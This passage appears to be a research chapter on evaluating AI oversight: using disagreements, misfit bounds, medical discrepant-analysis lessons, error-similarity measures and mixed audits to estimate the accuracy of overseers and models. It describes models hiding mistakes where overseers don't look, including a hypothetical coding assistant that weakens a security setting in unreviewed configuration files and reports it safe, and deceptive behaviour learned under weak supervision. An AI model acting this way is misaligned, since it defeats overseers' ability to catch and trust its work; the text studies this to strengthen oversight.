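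Yang and colleagues call this deception, and note that the share grew faster than the blind spot itself, so a larger blind spot can't be the whole explanation. But the students may simply have followed a second goal where the weak labels did least to counter it, since an unsure supervisor gives labels close to 50%. Training only on the supervisor's correct and confident labels didn't help, which fits this explanation because the student then gets few labels on the kinds of question its supervisor finds hard. Passing the supervision through a model of intermediate size reduced the problem only slightly.

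Some of these new errors don't show up as disagreements. Each question has only two answers, so if the supervisor is wrong and the student changes from right to wrong, they end up giving the same wrong answer. A new error shows up as a disagreement only when the supervisor had the right answer but wasn't sure of it. Comparing the student with a copy trained without the second goal would reveal both kinds of error, because the two copies give different answers to all of these questions.

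## What disagreement can measure without labels

Once two systems have answered the same questions, a tester can count their disagreements without knowing any of the right answers. For yes/no questions, this count sets a minimum on their mistakes. Every disagreement contains exactly one mistake, every shared error contains two, and every correct agreement contains none. Therefore

errors of A + errors of B = disagreements + 2 × shared errors

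In the running example, the overseer makes 300 errors and the model makes 100. They disagree on 280 items and share 60 errors. The two error counts add up to the number of disagreements plus twice the number of shared errors: 300 + 100 = 280 + 2 × 60.

Without labels, the tester knows only that the two systems disagree on 280 cases. They must make at least 280 errors between them, so they can't both be more than 86% accurate. The tester can't tell how many errors they share, which could be anything from 0 to 720, or which system is wrong when they disagree, because swapping the overseer's answers with the model's would leave the count unchanged. On multiple-choice questions, both systems can be wrong when they disagree, so the minimum still holds but the equation doesn't.

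The same counting shows when agreement with a second system is a good estimate of accuracy. A form of the identity in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) is

accuracy of A − agreement rate = error rate of B − 2 × shared error rate

In the running example, this is 90% − 72% = 30% − 2 × 6%. Agreement equals A's accuracy only if A shares exactly half of B's errors. If A shares more than half, agreement overstates A's accuracy.

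### Adding a third system

Three systems give three agreement rates, one for each pair. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used such rates to estimate accuracies without any labels, and came within a few percent of the truth on two real datasets. The simplest version assumes that errors are independent, so that the shared error rate is the product of the two individual error rates. The identity then becomes

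(2 × accuracy of A − 1) × (2 × accuracy of B − 1) = 2 × agreement rate − 1

Three such equations determine three accuracies, provided the systems do better than chance. But the estimates go wrong if two of the systems share more errors than independence predicts. Suppose a third system is 80% accurate, and its errors are independent of both the overseer's and the model's:

| | True accuracy | Estimate if overseer and model share 30 errors | Estimate if they share 60 |
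|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Model | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| Third system | 80% | 80% | 76% |

If the overseer and the model made errors independently, they would share about 30. When they share 60 instead, their matching answers appear to confirm each other, and the third system loses credit for disagreeing with their shared mistakes.

If the systems' errors can be dependent, there are more unknown error rates than equations. A set of *m* systems has 2^*m* − 1 individual and joint error rates, or 8,191 for 13 classifiers (*Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation*, 2018). Platanios and colleagues therefore add constraints, such as keeping the dependence between systems as small as possible. That is a poor assumption for a model trained on the overseer's labels, because it may have learned the overseer's mistakes.

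*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) argues that even the solution for independent classifiers is incorrect. One difficulty is that errors can be independent within each type of item without being independent overall. Suppose half of all outputs are bad, and two monitors each miss 40% of the bad ones but never flag a good one. Each monitor has a 20% error rate, so multiplying their error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 4% of outputs. If their misses are independent among the bad outputs, both will be wrong on 8%.

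### Alarms based on logical consistency

Disagreements can also prove that at least one judge in a group falls short of a standard, without an estimate of anyone's accuracy. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect. If two yes/no judges are each at least 90% accurate, each is wrong on at most 10% of items, so by the counting identity they can disagree on at most 20%. A higher disagreement rate proves that at least one judge is less than 90% accurate.

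Corrada-Emmanuel's method handles more than two answers, and requires each judge to reach a minimum accuracy on every type of answer. One test used 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges decide whether chatbot answer A or B is better, or whether they tie. The graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. One grader chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. The alarm works as follows:

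1. Assume some set of totals for the unknown answer key, such as 5 As, 5 Bs and 15 ties. With 25 items, there are 351 possibilities.
2. Work out the best each grader could have done. A grader who said "tie" only 3 times can be right on at most 3 of 15 ties, or 20%.
3. Rule out these totals if they force at least one grader below the required accuracy on some answer.
4. Sound the alarm if this rules out all 351 possibilities.

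Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm sounds for any requirement above 46%, but the published totals don't support this. Suppose the answer key contains 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties. The first grader could then be right on 5 As, 10 Bs and all 4 ties, and the second on 4 As, all 15 Bs and 3 ties. Both would be right at least two-thirds of the time on every type of answer. No other mix of answers in the key allows a higher minimum, so the alarm should sound only for requirements above 67%. The graders actually did much worse. Judged by the majority votes of human experts, one recognised only about 14% of the ties.

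Totals can also hide disagreements on individual items. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes two judges with identical totals that never give the same answer to the same question. In this case, an alarm that counts pairs of answers would go off when one based on totals would not.

If a correct answer key exists and the alarm is calculated correctly, it goes off only when at least one judge is at fault. It can't identify which judge, and it can't detect mistakes that the judges share. Two copies of the same flawed judge would never set it off. Training one judge to imitate another would also stop it from going off, without making either judge more accurate.

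The same reasoning applies to human experts. MT-Bench's experts agree about 80% of the time, and two experts who disagree on 20% of items can't both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers should report this kind of limit whenever they build an answer key from the judgements of experts who disagree.

### The misfit theorem

The counting identity treats two systems alike. When one of them learned from the other, the training process provides extra information. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur used it in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to prove that, under certain conditions,

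student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Here both systems predict numbers, and error means the average squared difference between their predictions and the true values. *Misfit* is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and its supervisor's labels. We can measure misfit without reference labels, so the theorem lets us infer a guaranteed improvement from observable disagreement.

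The proof has a simple geometric picture. Treat every possible set of predictions as a point, with squared distance equal to the average squared difference. Let *t* be the target (the true values), *w* the weak supervisor's labels and *s* the trained student. The student can reach only some of the points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest to *w*. Expanding the square gives

‖*w* − *t*‖² = ‖*w* − *s*‖² + ‖*s* − *t*‖² + 2⟨*w* − *s*, *s* − *t*⟩

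where ⟨ , ⟩ is the average product of two quantities. The first three terms are the supervisor's error, the misfit and the student's error. If the last term were negative, a small step from *s* towards *t* would bring the student closer to *w*. This is impossible if the student can take that step, because *s* is already the nearest reachable point. The last term is therefore at least zero, which gives the theorem.

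Suppose a student estimates repair costs for a red car and a blue car of the same model, but can't use colour, so it must give both cars the same estimate. The true cost is $400 for each. The supervisor says $700 for the red car and $300 for the blue one, and the student learns the average, $500. In units of $100, the supervisor's mean squared error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5, the misfit between student and supervisor is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4, and the student's error is 1. The student has filtered out the mistake about colour but copied the supervisor's average overestimate of $100. A student that could use colour would copy both estimates exactly, so the misfit would be zero and its error would equal the supervisor's.

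The theorem makes no assumption about the supervisor's mistakes, but it has three main conditions:

- The loss is squared error.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training changes only a final linear layer, but generally not if it changes the whole network.
- The target is within the student's reach, so some function the student could learn gives the right answers.

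The student must also find the best fit over all inputs. A second theorem covers finite samples and targets the student cannot quite match, but it adds error terms. One grows with the square root of the smallest error the student could achieve. Two others shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

The third condition matters most for oversight. If the red car's repair really costs $700 and the blue car's $300, the supervisor is right about both. The student still answers $500 for both and the misfit is still 4, but the student is worse than its supervisor by 4.

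The researchers' experiments show the same reversal. On synthetic data, the student's gain matched the misfit almost exactly. When the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit instead matched the accuracy the student lost. The larger model wasn't always the better one, because with little pretraining data the smaller network learned the more useful representation.

On real molecules, the simple bound was slightly too optimistic. Charikar and colleagues trained eight versions of a student model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, each on labels from a different supervisor. Every version's error was higher than the bound, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. In the best case, the error was 1.07 and the bound was 0.90. The version with the lowest bound was still the most accurate, but calculating the supervisors' errors requires reference labels.

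### Beyond squared loss and convexity

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to a family of loss functions called Bregman divergences. These include squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For classifiers that output probabilities, the result is

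student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − KL(student ‖ supervisor)

The KL term depends on the order of its two distributions. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 10% and the supervisor gives it 70%, the divergence is 0.79 with the student first and 1.03 with the supervisor first. Ordinary training minimises the version with the supervisor first, but this theorem requires the student to minimise the version with the student first. A lower cross-entropy also doesn't guarantee fewer wrong answers, because cross-entropy depends on how confident the answers are.

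Standard classifiers break the convexity condition because often no single classifier of the same type can produce the average of two classifiers' probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this by training a weighted average of *k* classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as *k* grows. In their experiments, the misfit already tracked the gain closely at *k* = 100. The student must still be able to represent the target.

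Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both the convexity condition and the condition on the student's reach. Their result, first released in 2025, averages over the randomness in how supervisors and students are trained, and adds an explicit correction:

student's average error ≤ supervisor's average error − average misfit + residual

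Many different supervisors could have produced the same student. The residual is zero if the student's predictions equal the average of those supervisors' predictions. For squared error, the residual is twice the typical size of the student's error multiplied by the typical distance between the student's predictions and that average. The student's error depends on the right answers, so a tester can't calculate the residual from unlabelled data alone.

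Xu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, the residual shrinks to zero as the student grows, while the misfit approaches a positive value. The supervisors in this model vary randomly around a common mean, and a large student averages out some of that variation. The guarantee holds on average over many possible supervisors, so a particular student may still be worse than its own supervisor.

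### The same data with opposite conclusions

The two cases that Li and Cai construct show how much depends on the target being within reach. Both cases use three independent coins, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The supervisor and the student it produces are

supervisor = 2*u* + *z* + *v*

student = 2*u* + *z*

They differ only by *v*, and *v*² is always 1, so the misfit is 1. Now consider two possible targets, ½*u* + *v* and −½*u* − *v*. Because the coins are independent, the average square of any combination is the sum of its squared coefficients. With the first target, the supervisor's error is 1.5*u* + *z*, which averages 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 when squared. The student's error is 1.5*u* + *z* − *v*, which averages 4.25. The same calculation gives the second column:

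| | Target is ½*u* + *v* | Target is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | 3 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |

The student ignores *v* in both worlds. This makes it worse in the first, where the supervisor is right about *v*, and better in the second, where the supervisor has the sign of *v* wrong. Unlabelled data look the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only them to judge whether the student has improved will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

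The squared loss and the convex class satisfy the misfit theorem's other conditions. Only the condition on the target fails, because both targets depend on *v*. If the student were trained on correct labels, its error would be 1 in both worlds, which is lower than the supervisor's.

For students of this kind, Li and Cai give the exact gain:

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (target × residual)

where the residual here is the supervisor's label minus the student's prediction. In the example, the residual is *v*, and its average product with the target is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second. The gain is therefore 1 − 2 or 1 + 2. If the target is within reach, the average product is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

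On yes/no questions, the gain is the student's lead over its supervisor, which equals the disagreement rate only if the student wins every disagreement.

An outside assumption can sometimes replace labels. Suppose the tester knows that the part of the target beyond the student's reach has a typical size (the square root of its average square) of at most ρ. In the coin example, the gain must then be between 1 − 2ρ and 1 + 2ρ, so it is positive if ρ is below one-half. In both worlds ρ is 1, which allows any gain from −1 to 3. The tester can't establish ρ from disagreements, so has to justify it in some other way.

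Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem. The difference between two supervisors' predictions equals the difference between their errors, because the target cancels out. If three graders give an essay 62, 65 and 70 marks, the third grader's error is 8 marks higher than the first's, whatever the right mark is. But if the right mark is 50, all three are far too generous, and their disagreements don't show it. Li and Cai prove that no comparison of supervisors' predictions can reveal this common error. The common error can also change which supervisors a developer should trust. In their example with a second supervisor, −2*u* + *z* − *v*, the best mixture for training gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other.

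This uncertainty remains even if the target is within reach. With targets of ½*u* and −½*u*, each student is certain to beat its own supervisor by 1, but the best weights are 5/8 for one target and 3/8 for the other.

### How many reference labels are needed

The number of labels depends on the question. In the running example, rough requirements are:

| Question | Reference labels needed |
|---|---|
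| Is at least one system less than 90% accurate? | None, because 280 disagreements exceed the 200 errors that two 90% accurate systems could make |
| Which system is more accurate? | About 20, all on disagreements |
| How accurate is each system? | About 100 more, on agreements |

Twenty labelled disagreements would typically split 17 to 3 in the model's favour, and two equally accurate systems would produce a split that uneven only about 0.3% of the time. A random sample of 100 agreements would estimate the number of shared errors to within about 40. Each system's accuracy would therefore be uncertain by about 4 percentage points, on top of any uncertainty from the disagreements.

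Li and Cai also distinguish between two uses of labels for systems that predict numbers. Testing whether a student beats its supervisor takes a number of labels proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the gain, so detecting half the gain takes four times as many. Checking many supervisors at once takes few extra labels if they all leave the same question unanswered. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of getting at least one answer wrong, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for anything from 2 to 256 supervisors that shared a question. When the questions were independent, the number rose from 175 to 749 over the same range.

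Choosing how much weight to give each supervisor is a separate task. With *n* random labels and *m* supervisors, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n*. This bound doesn't depend on the student's size, because the labels are used only to choose how to combine *m* fixed sets of predictions.

Labeling a random sample of inputs can still miss rare ones. Li and Cai prove that these omissions can cause most of the error in choosing weights, even when the labels contain no noise.

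## Labelling disagreements and auditing agreements

Testers need reference labels to decide which side of a disagreement is right. It is a mistake to use all the labels on disagreements and assume that shared answers are correct, though a tester with few labels will be tempted to do so. Medical researchers have often made this mistake, which is called *discrepant analysis*.

### Discrepant analysis in medicine

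Laboratories often have to compare a new test for a disease with an older one that also makes mistakes, because a definitive check is too expensive or doesn't exist. In discrepant analysis, the laboratory gives everyone both tests and runs a third test only on people whose results conflict. Where the third test contradicts the older one, the laboratory corrects the older result. It then scores the new test against the corrected results.

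The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic tests before they go on sale. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The new and old tests disagree on nine people, and a perfect third test finds that the new one is right about eight of them. The two tests agree on the other 211, but both are wrong about seven. Discrepant analysis counts those seven as correct:

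| Score of the new test | Against the older test | After discrepant analysis | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (people with the condition who test positive) | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity (people without it who test negative) | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| All results | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Sensitivity suffers most because six of the seven shared errors are people with the condition whom both tests missed.

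The third test doesn't have to be accurate to raise the new test's apparent score. The FDA points out that settling the conflicting results by coin toss would also raise it, because a correction can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. In this example, a coin would favour the new test in about half of the nine conflicts and raise its overall score from 95.9% to about 98%.

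Researchers used discrepant analysis because errors in the older test usually make a new test look worse than it is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that detects 98% of cases but appears to detect only 67.1%. Discrepant analysis raises scores, so researchers debated whether using it was better than leaving them unadjusted. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that either the adjusted or the unadjusted score can be closer to the truth. In the FDA's example, discrepant analysis brings specificity closer to its true value but moves sensitivity further away.

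The FDA advises companies not to report scores revised in this way, but the practice continues. In 2024, *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses, retested only the specimens with conflicting results, and scored both tests against the majority result of the three methods. When the two original tests agreed, their shared result counted as correct, whatever the third method would have found. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated conflicting results but left the scores unchanged.

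### The same mistake with an overseer and a model

In the running example, the overseer and the model disagree on 280 of 1,000 yes/no questions and share 60 errors. The scores depend on how the tester builds the answer key:

| Answer key | Model's score | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own answers | 72% | 100% |
| Shared answers, with a coin toss for each disagreement | About 86% | About 86% |
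| Shared answers, with an expert's label for each disagreement | 96% | 76% |
| An expert's label for every question | 90% | 70% |

Labelling only the disagreements preserves the 20-point gap between the model and the overseer but inflates both scores by 6 points, the rate of errors they share. The model then appears to make a sixth as many mistakes as the overseer (4% against 24%), when it actually makes a third as many (10% against 30%).

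Resolving the disagreements between two tests is enough to calculate the difference in their overall accuracy on the tested cases. In the FDA's example, the difference is (8 − 1)/220, or 3.2 percentage points, regardless of whether the tests were right when they agreed. The FDA warns that resolving disagreements can show which test is right more often but not by how much. That warning holds for ratios and for sensitivity, which requires knowing how many people have the condition, but not for the difference in overall accuracy.

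In the running example, the model's true accuracy is 90%. Discrepant analysis estimates it at 96%, which is closer than the 72% from simply comparing the model with the overseer. On yes/no questions, discrepant analysis is closer only when the number of shared errors is less than half the number of items that the model alone gets right. The running example meets this condition, with 60 shared errors and 240 items that the model alone gets right, but the FDA's example, with 7 and 8, does not. A tester who has labelled no agreements can't tell whether the condition holds.

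AI benchmarks are open to the same bias. If a benchmark's maintainers recheck only the labels that a leading model disputes, the model's score can rise but not fall, because nobody rechecks the questions where the model matched a wrong label.

### How alike models' mistakes are

The size of this bias depends on how many errors the two sides share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure of this overlap called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

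CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. For each question, this is the sum of p₁ × p₂ over the options, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to an option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

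expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1/(*k* − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and *k* is the number of options in a question. The second term is the chance that both models pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a positive value means they agree more often. Unlike CAPA, an older measure called error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

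In the running example, observed agreement is 72% and expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, so CAPA is 0.06/0.34, or about 0.18. Even if the overseer shared all the model's errors, CAPA would only reach 0.41, because a 20-point gap in accuracy forces the two to disagree on at least 20% of questions. A low CAPA can therefore reflect a difference in ability as well as different mistakes. CAPA also can't replace an audit, because calculating a₁ and a₂ requires the correct answers.

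The researchers first used CAPA to study AI judges. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once as multiple choice and once in free form. Nine judge models then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and CAPA. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

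Some of this correlation reflects ability, since good judges resemble good models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. They haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks. To show that, they would need to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

This bias matters when a language model supplies the reference labels. Suppose a judge resembling the overseen model settles the 280 disagreements in the running example, and wrongly sides with that model on 20 of the 40 items where only the overseer is right. The model's lead would appear to be 24 points instead of 20. So even the comparison that needs no labels on agreements can give a wrong result if the judge shares one side's mistakes.

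The researchers also repeated weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Strong students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their weak supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor weakened the correlation to −0.35, so much of the original correlation may reflect that gap. On average, students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on weak labels, while students trained on correct labels reached 86.3%. A student would score 89.2% if it correctly answered every question that either its supervisor or the model trained on correct labels got right.

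The researchers sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels had answered them correctly, to find where the gains came from. Students got 71.9% right where the supervisor was wrong and the model trained on correct labels was right. They got 42.2% right where only the supervisor was right, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% may be luck, because two training runs of the same model don't make identical mistakes.

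Their most worrying result for oversight is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The trend appeared on both MMLU-Pro and a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

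Wrong answer keys can produce a similar trend, because two good models that both give the true answer to a mislabelled question appear to share an error. Suppose an answer key for yes/no questions is wrong 3% of the time, at random, and two models make independent mistakes. CAPA is then 0.02 if both models' true accuracy is 70%, and 0.33 if it is 95%. The models in the study were far from perfect on these benchmarks, so answer key errors probably explain only a little of the original result, but they could seriously distort a repeat of the study with today's models on the same questions.

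Later evidence supports this less directly. The 2026 comparison of 32 models described earlier found that answers from different model families have become more alike, but it didn't measure shared errors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of a decision-support system for treating children, in which AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. Panels of several models matched the physicians no better than the best single judge did.

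### Errors that leave no disagreement

Training can also select for shared errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe that writes up a doctor's appointment and leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the AI judge that grades the notes has no criterion for follow-up instructions, it may pass the note. A team that keeps whichever version of the scribe scores highest could then make the omission more common, while the judge's scores stay the same or improve.

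Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when an AI system that does safety research is trained to win human approval, the training removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the system isn't scheming. They also expect AI systems' mistakes to be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the systems share weights, data and training methods.

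Two kinds of training would have this effect in the running example:

- Suppose developers have experts label all 280 disagreements and train the model until it corrects its 40 mistakes there, with no change elsewhere. The model's accuracy rises to 94%, and its 60 remaining errors are all shared. On a new test confined to disagreements, the model is right every time.
- Suppose developers instead train the model on the overseer's approval alone, and it learns to give the overseer's answer to everything. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. There are now 300 shared errors and no disagreements, so there is nothing left to test.

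A model that misbehaved deliberately could also avoid disagreements by misbehaving only where its reviewer doesn't look. Suppose a coding assistant has learned that its reviewer never opens configuration files, and it weakens a security setting in one of them. The assistant reports that the change is safe, and the reviewer agrees. A tester who labels only disagreements will miss this case, however many they label.

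Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any a human would make, which reviewers may struggle to recognise. An overseer who only reads and approves the model's work can miss such a mistake, whereas one who does the task independently will usually disagree with the model, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. But with long pieces of work, such as a research report, the overseer often can't produce an independent version to compare.

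An overseer who reviews the same material again in the same way will probably approve it again. An audit of agreements therefore needs labels from someone with an advantage the overseer lacked, such as expert training, more time, the result of running the code, or knowledge of how the case turned out.

### Designing a mixed test

Medical statisticians solved the problem of discrepant analysis by also checking a random sample of agreements. Hawkins and colleagues credit the idea to Meier in 1998 and show how to calculate the results. The FDA describes a version that checks every disagreement and a random sample of agreements. For an oversight test, the procedure could be:

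1. Record the overseer's unaided answer and the model's answer to every item.
2. Draw one random sample from the disagreements and another from the agreements.
3. Shuffle the two samples together, and give them to experts who can't see either side's answer or which sample an item came from.
4. Apply importance weights to the labels.

The third step matters because an expert who knows both sides agreed has a reason to accept their answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend hiding the AI judge's verdict from auditors. They cite a mammogram study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

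Suppose a tester of the running example can afford 200 labels and spends 140 on disagreements and 60 on agreements. Each disagreement label then represents two items and each agreement label represents 12. A typical result would be 20 model errors and 120 overseer errors among the disagreements, and 5 shared errors among the agreements. The estimates are

model's errors = 20 × 2 + 5 × 12 = 100

overseer's errors = 120 × 2 + 5 × 12 = 300

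Both are correct. Without the weights, the overseer would appear to be wrong on 125 of the 200 labelled items, for an accuracy of 37.5% instead of 70%.

How to divide the labels depends on what the tester wants to know. With 200 labels drawn with replacement, the standard errors would be:

| Labels on disagreements and agreements | Error in the model's lead | Error in the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
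| 200 and 0 | 1.4 points | Not measured |
| 140 and 60 | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 and 100 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 67 and 133 | 2.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Simple random sample of all items | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |

To estimate the model's accuracy most precisely, a test would put two-thirds of its labels on agreements, but this is hardly better than a simple random sample. Splitting the items into groups helps only if their error rates are very different, and here the model is wrong on 14% of disagreements and 8% of agreements. Putting most of the labels on disagreements gives a better comparison but a somewhat less precise estimate of accuracy.

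The method can save more perfect tests when the groups differ more. In a made-up example with 3,000 specimens, Hawkins and colleagues ran a perfect test on 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results from a new test and an older one (both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of conflict). They estimated the new test's sensitivity at 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. They calculated that the same precision would have taken about 1,450 perfect tests on randomly chosen specimens, instead of 800. Comparing the new test only with the older one gave a sensitivity of 90%, and using the perfect test to correct only the conflicts would have given 98.6%.

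### What a clean audit proves

If an audit of 60 randomly chosen agreements finds no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate among agreements is below about 5%. At an error rate of 5%, the chance that all 60 would be correct is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. More generally, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n* after *n* audited items with no errors. One error among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%.

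A limit of 5% still allows about 35 shared errors among 720 agreements. The real rate in the running example is 8.3%, so an audit of 60 agreements would almost certainly include at least one error. The same audit would be very unlikely to include a failure that affects one agreement in 10,000, and ruling out such a failure would take about 30,000 labels. A random audit can therefore show that ordinary shared errors are uncommon, but it gives little protection against a model that misbehaves very rarely and only where the overseer would approve.

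A third system from a different background, suggested earlier for exposing shared faults, can also guide the audit. Suppose it is 80% accurate and its errors are independent of the other two systems' errors. It will disagree with the shared answer on 48 of the 60 shared errors and on 132 of the 660 correct agreements. Those 180 items have an error rate of 27%, compared with 2% for the remaining 540, so the tester could label a larger share of them and adjust the weights. This works best if the third system has a low CAPA with each of the other two. The tester still needs to label a random sample of the 540, because they include 12 shared errors.

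An audit large enough to estimate how many shared errors exist may be too small to test whether a tool catches them. If a monitor flagged three of the five shared errors in the sample of 60, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. A more precise estimate would need a larger set of known errors, which could come from items that experts consider high-risk. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend analysing such targeted samples separately from random ones.

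### When the reference labels are uncertain

All these calculations assume that the expert is right. Suppose the expert instead mislabels 5% of items at random. Because the agreements are mostly correct, most of the expert's mistakes there will create shared errors that don't exist:

| | True value | Expected measurement with 5% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 60 | 90 |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 86% |
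| Overseer's accuracy | 70% | 68% |
| Model's lead | 20 points | 18 points |

Random labelling mistakes therefore make both systems look worse, whereas ignoring the agreements has the opposite effect. Labelling mistakes also prevent an audit from confirming an error rate well below the expert's own, because this expert would be expected to mark three of 60 agreements as wrong even if all of them were correct.

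Having a second expert recheck only the agreements that the first marked as wrong would be discrepant analysis again, because the recheck can remove supposed shared errors but can't add any that the first expert missed. In this example the harm would be small, since the first expert would miss only about one shared error in 20. The harm could be large if experts tend to miss the same errors as the overseer. Having two experts independently label every audited item avoids the problem but doubles the labelling work.

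If no trustworthy expert exists, the FDA considers that using a third imperfect opinion only to settle conflicts gives little or no usable information about a test's performance. Statistical models can estimate accuracy from several imperfect tests, but different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates. The FDA advises reporting the range of results under different assumptions.

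Sometimes experts disagree because the question has no single right answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement served as the reference. They recommend that experts settle disagreements about facts, such as whether a note includes the emergency instruction. When the question is one of judgement, such as whether a note is complete enough, they recommend that the report keep the experts' different answers and show where the AI judge's answer falls among them.

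Language models used as labellers can be even less stable. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial medical scribes in which changing only the labelling model's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. A tester who relies on such a model should finalize its instructions before seeing any results.

Testers can check whether uncertain labels matter by recalculating the result with each defensible set. If one expert finds the model right on 240 of the 280 disagreements, it leads the overseer by 20 points. If another finds it right on only 200, it still leads by 12. Comparisons between oversight tools are often closer. In the earlier example, the overseer rejected 68 of the model's answers, 40 rightly and 28 wrongly. Relabelling six of the right rejections as wrong would erase the tool's advantage over deferring to the model.

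## Testing judges and human reviewers

A judge that always accepts the model's answer matches the model's accuracy without catching any mistakes. A reviewer can even score higher than the model without checking its answers, by giving their own answer when they are sure and copying the model's otherwise. Testers need to look at what a judge does when the model is wrong to find out whether it can detect errors.

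### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In an influential experiment, Bowman and colleagues had people answer four-option multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and others from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. People had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story, but the chatbot had the full text.

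| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The human results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task who had outperformed the chatbot without help, because the design requires people who know less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in real oversight.

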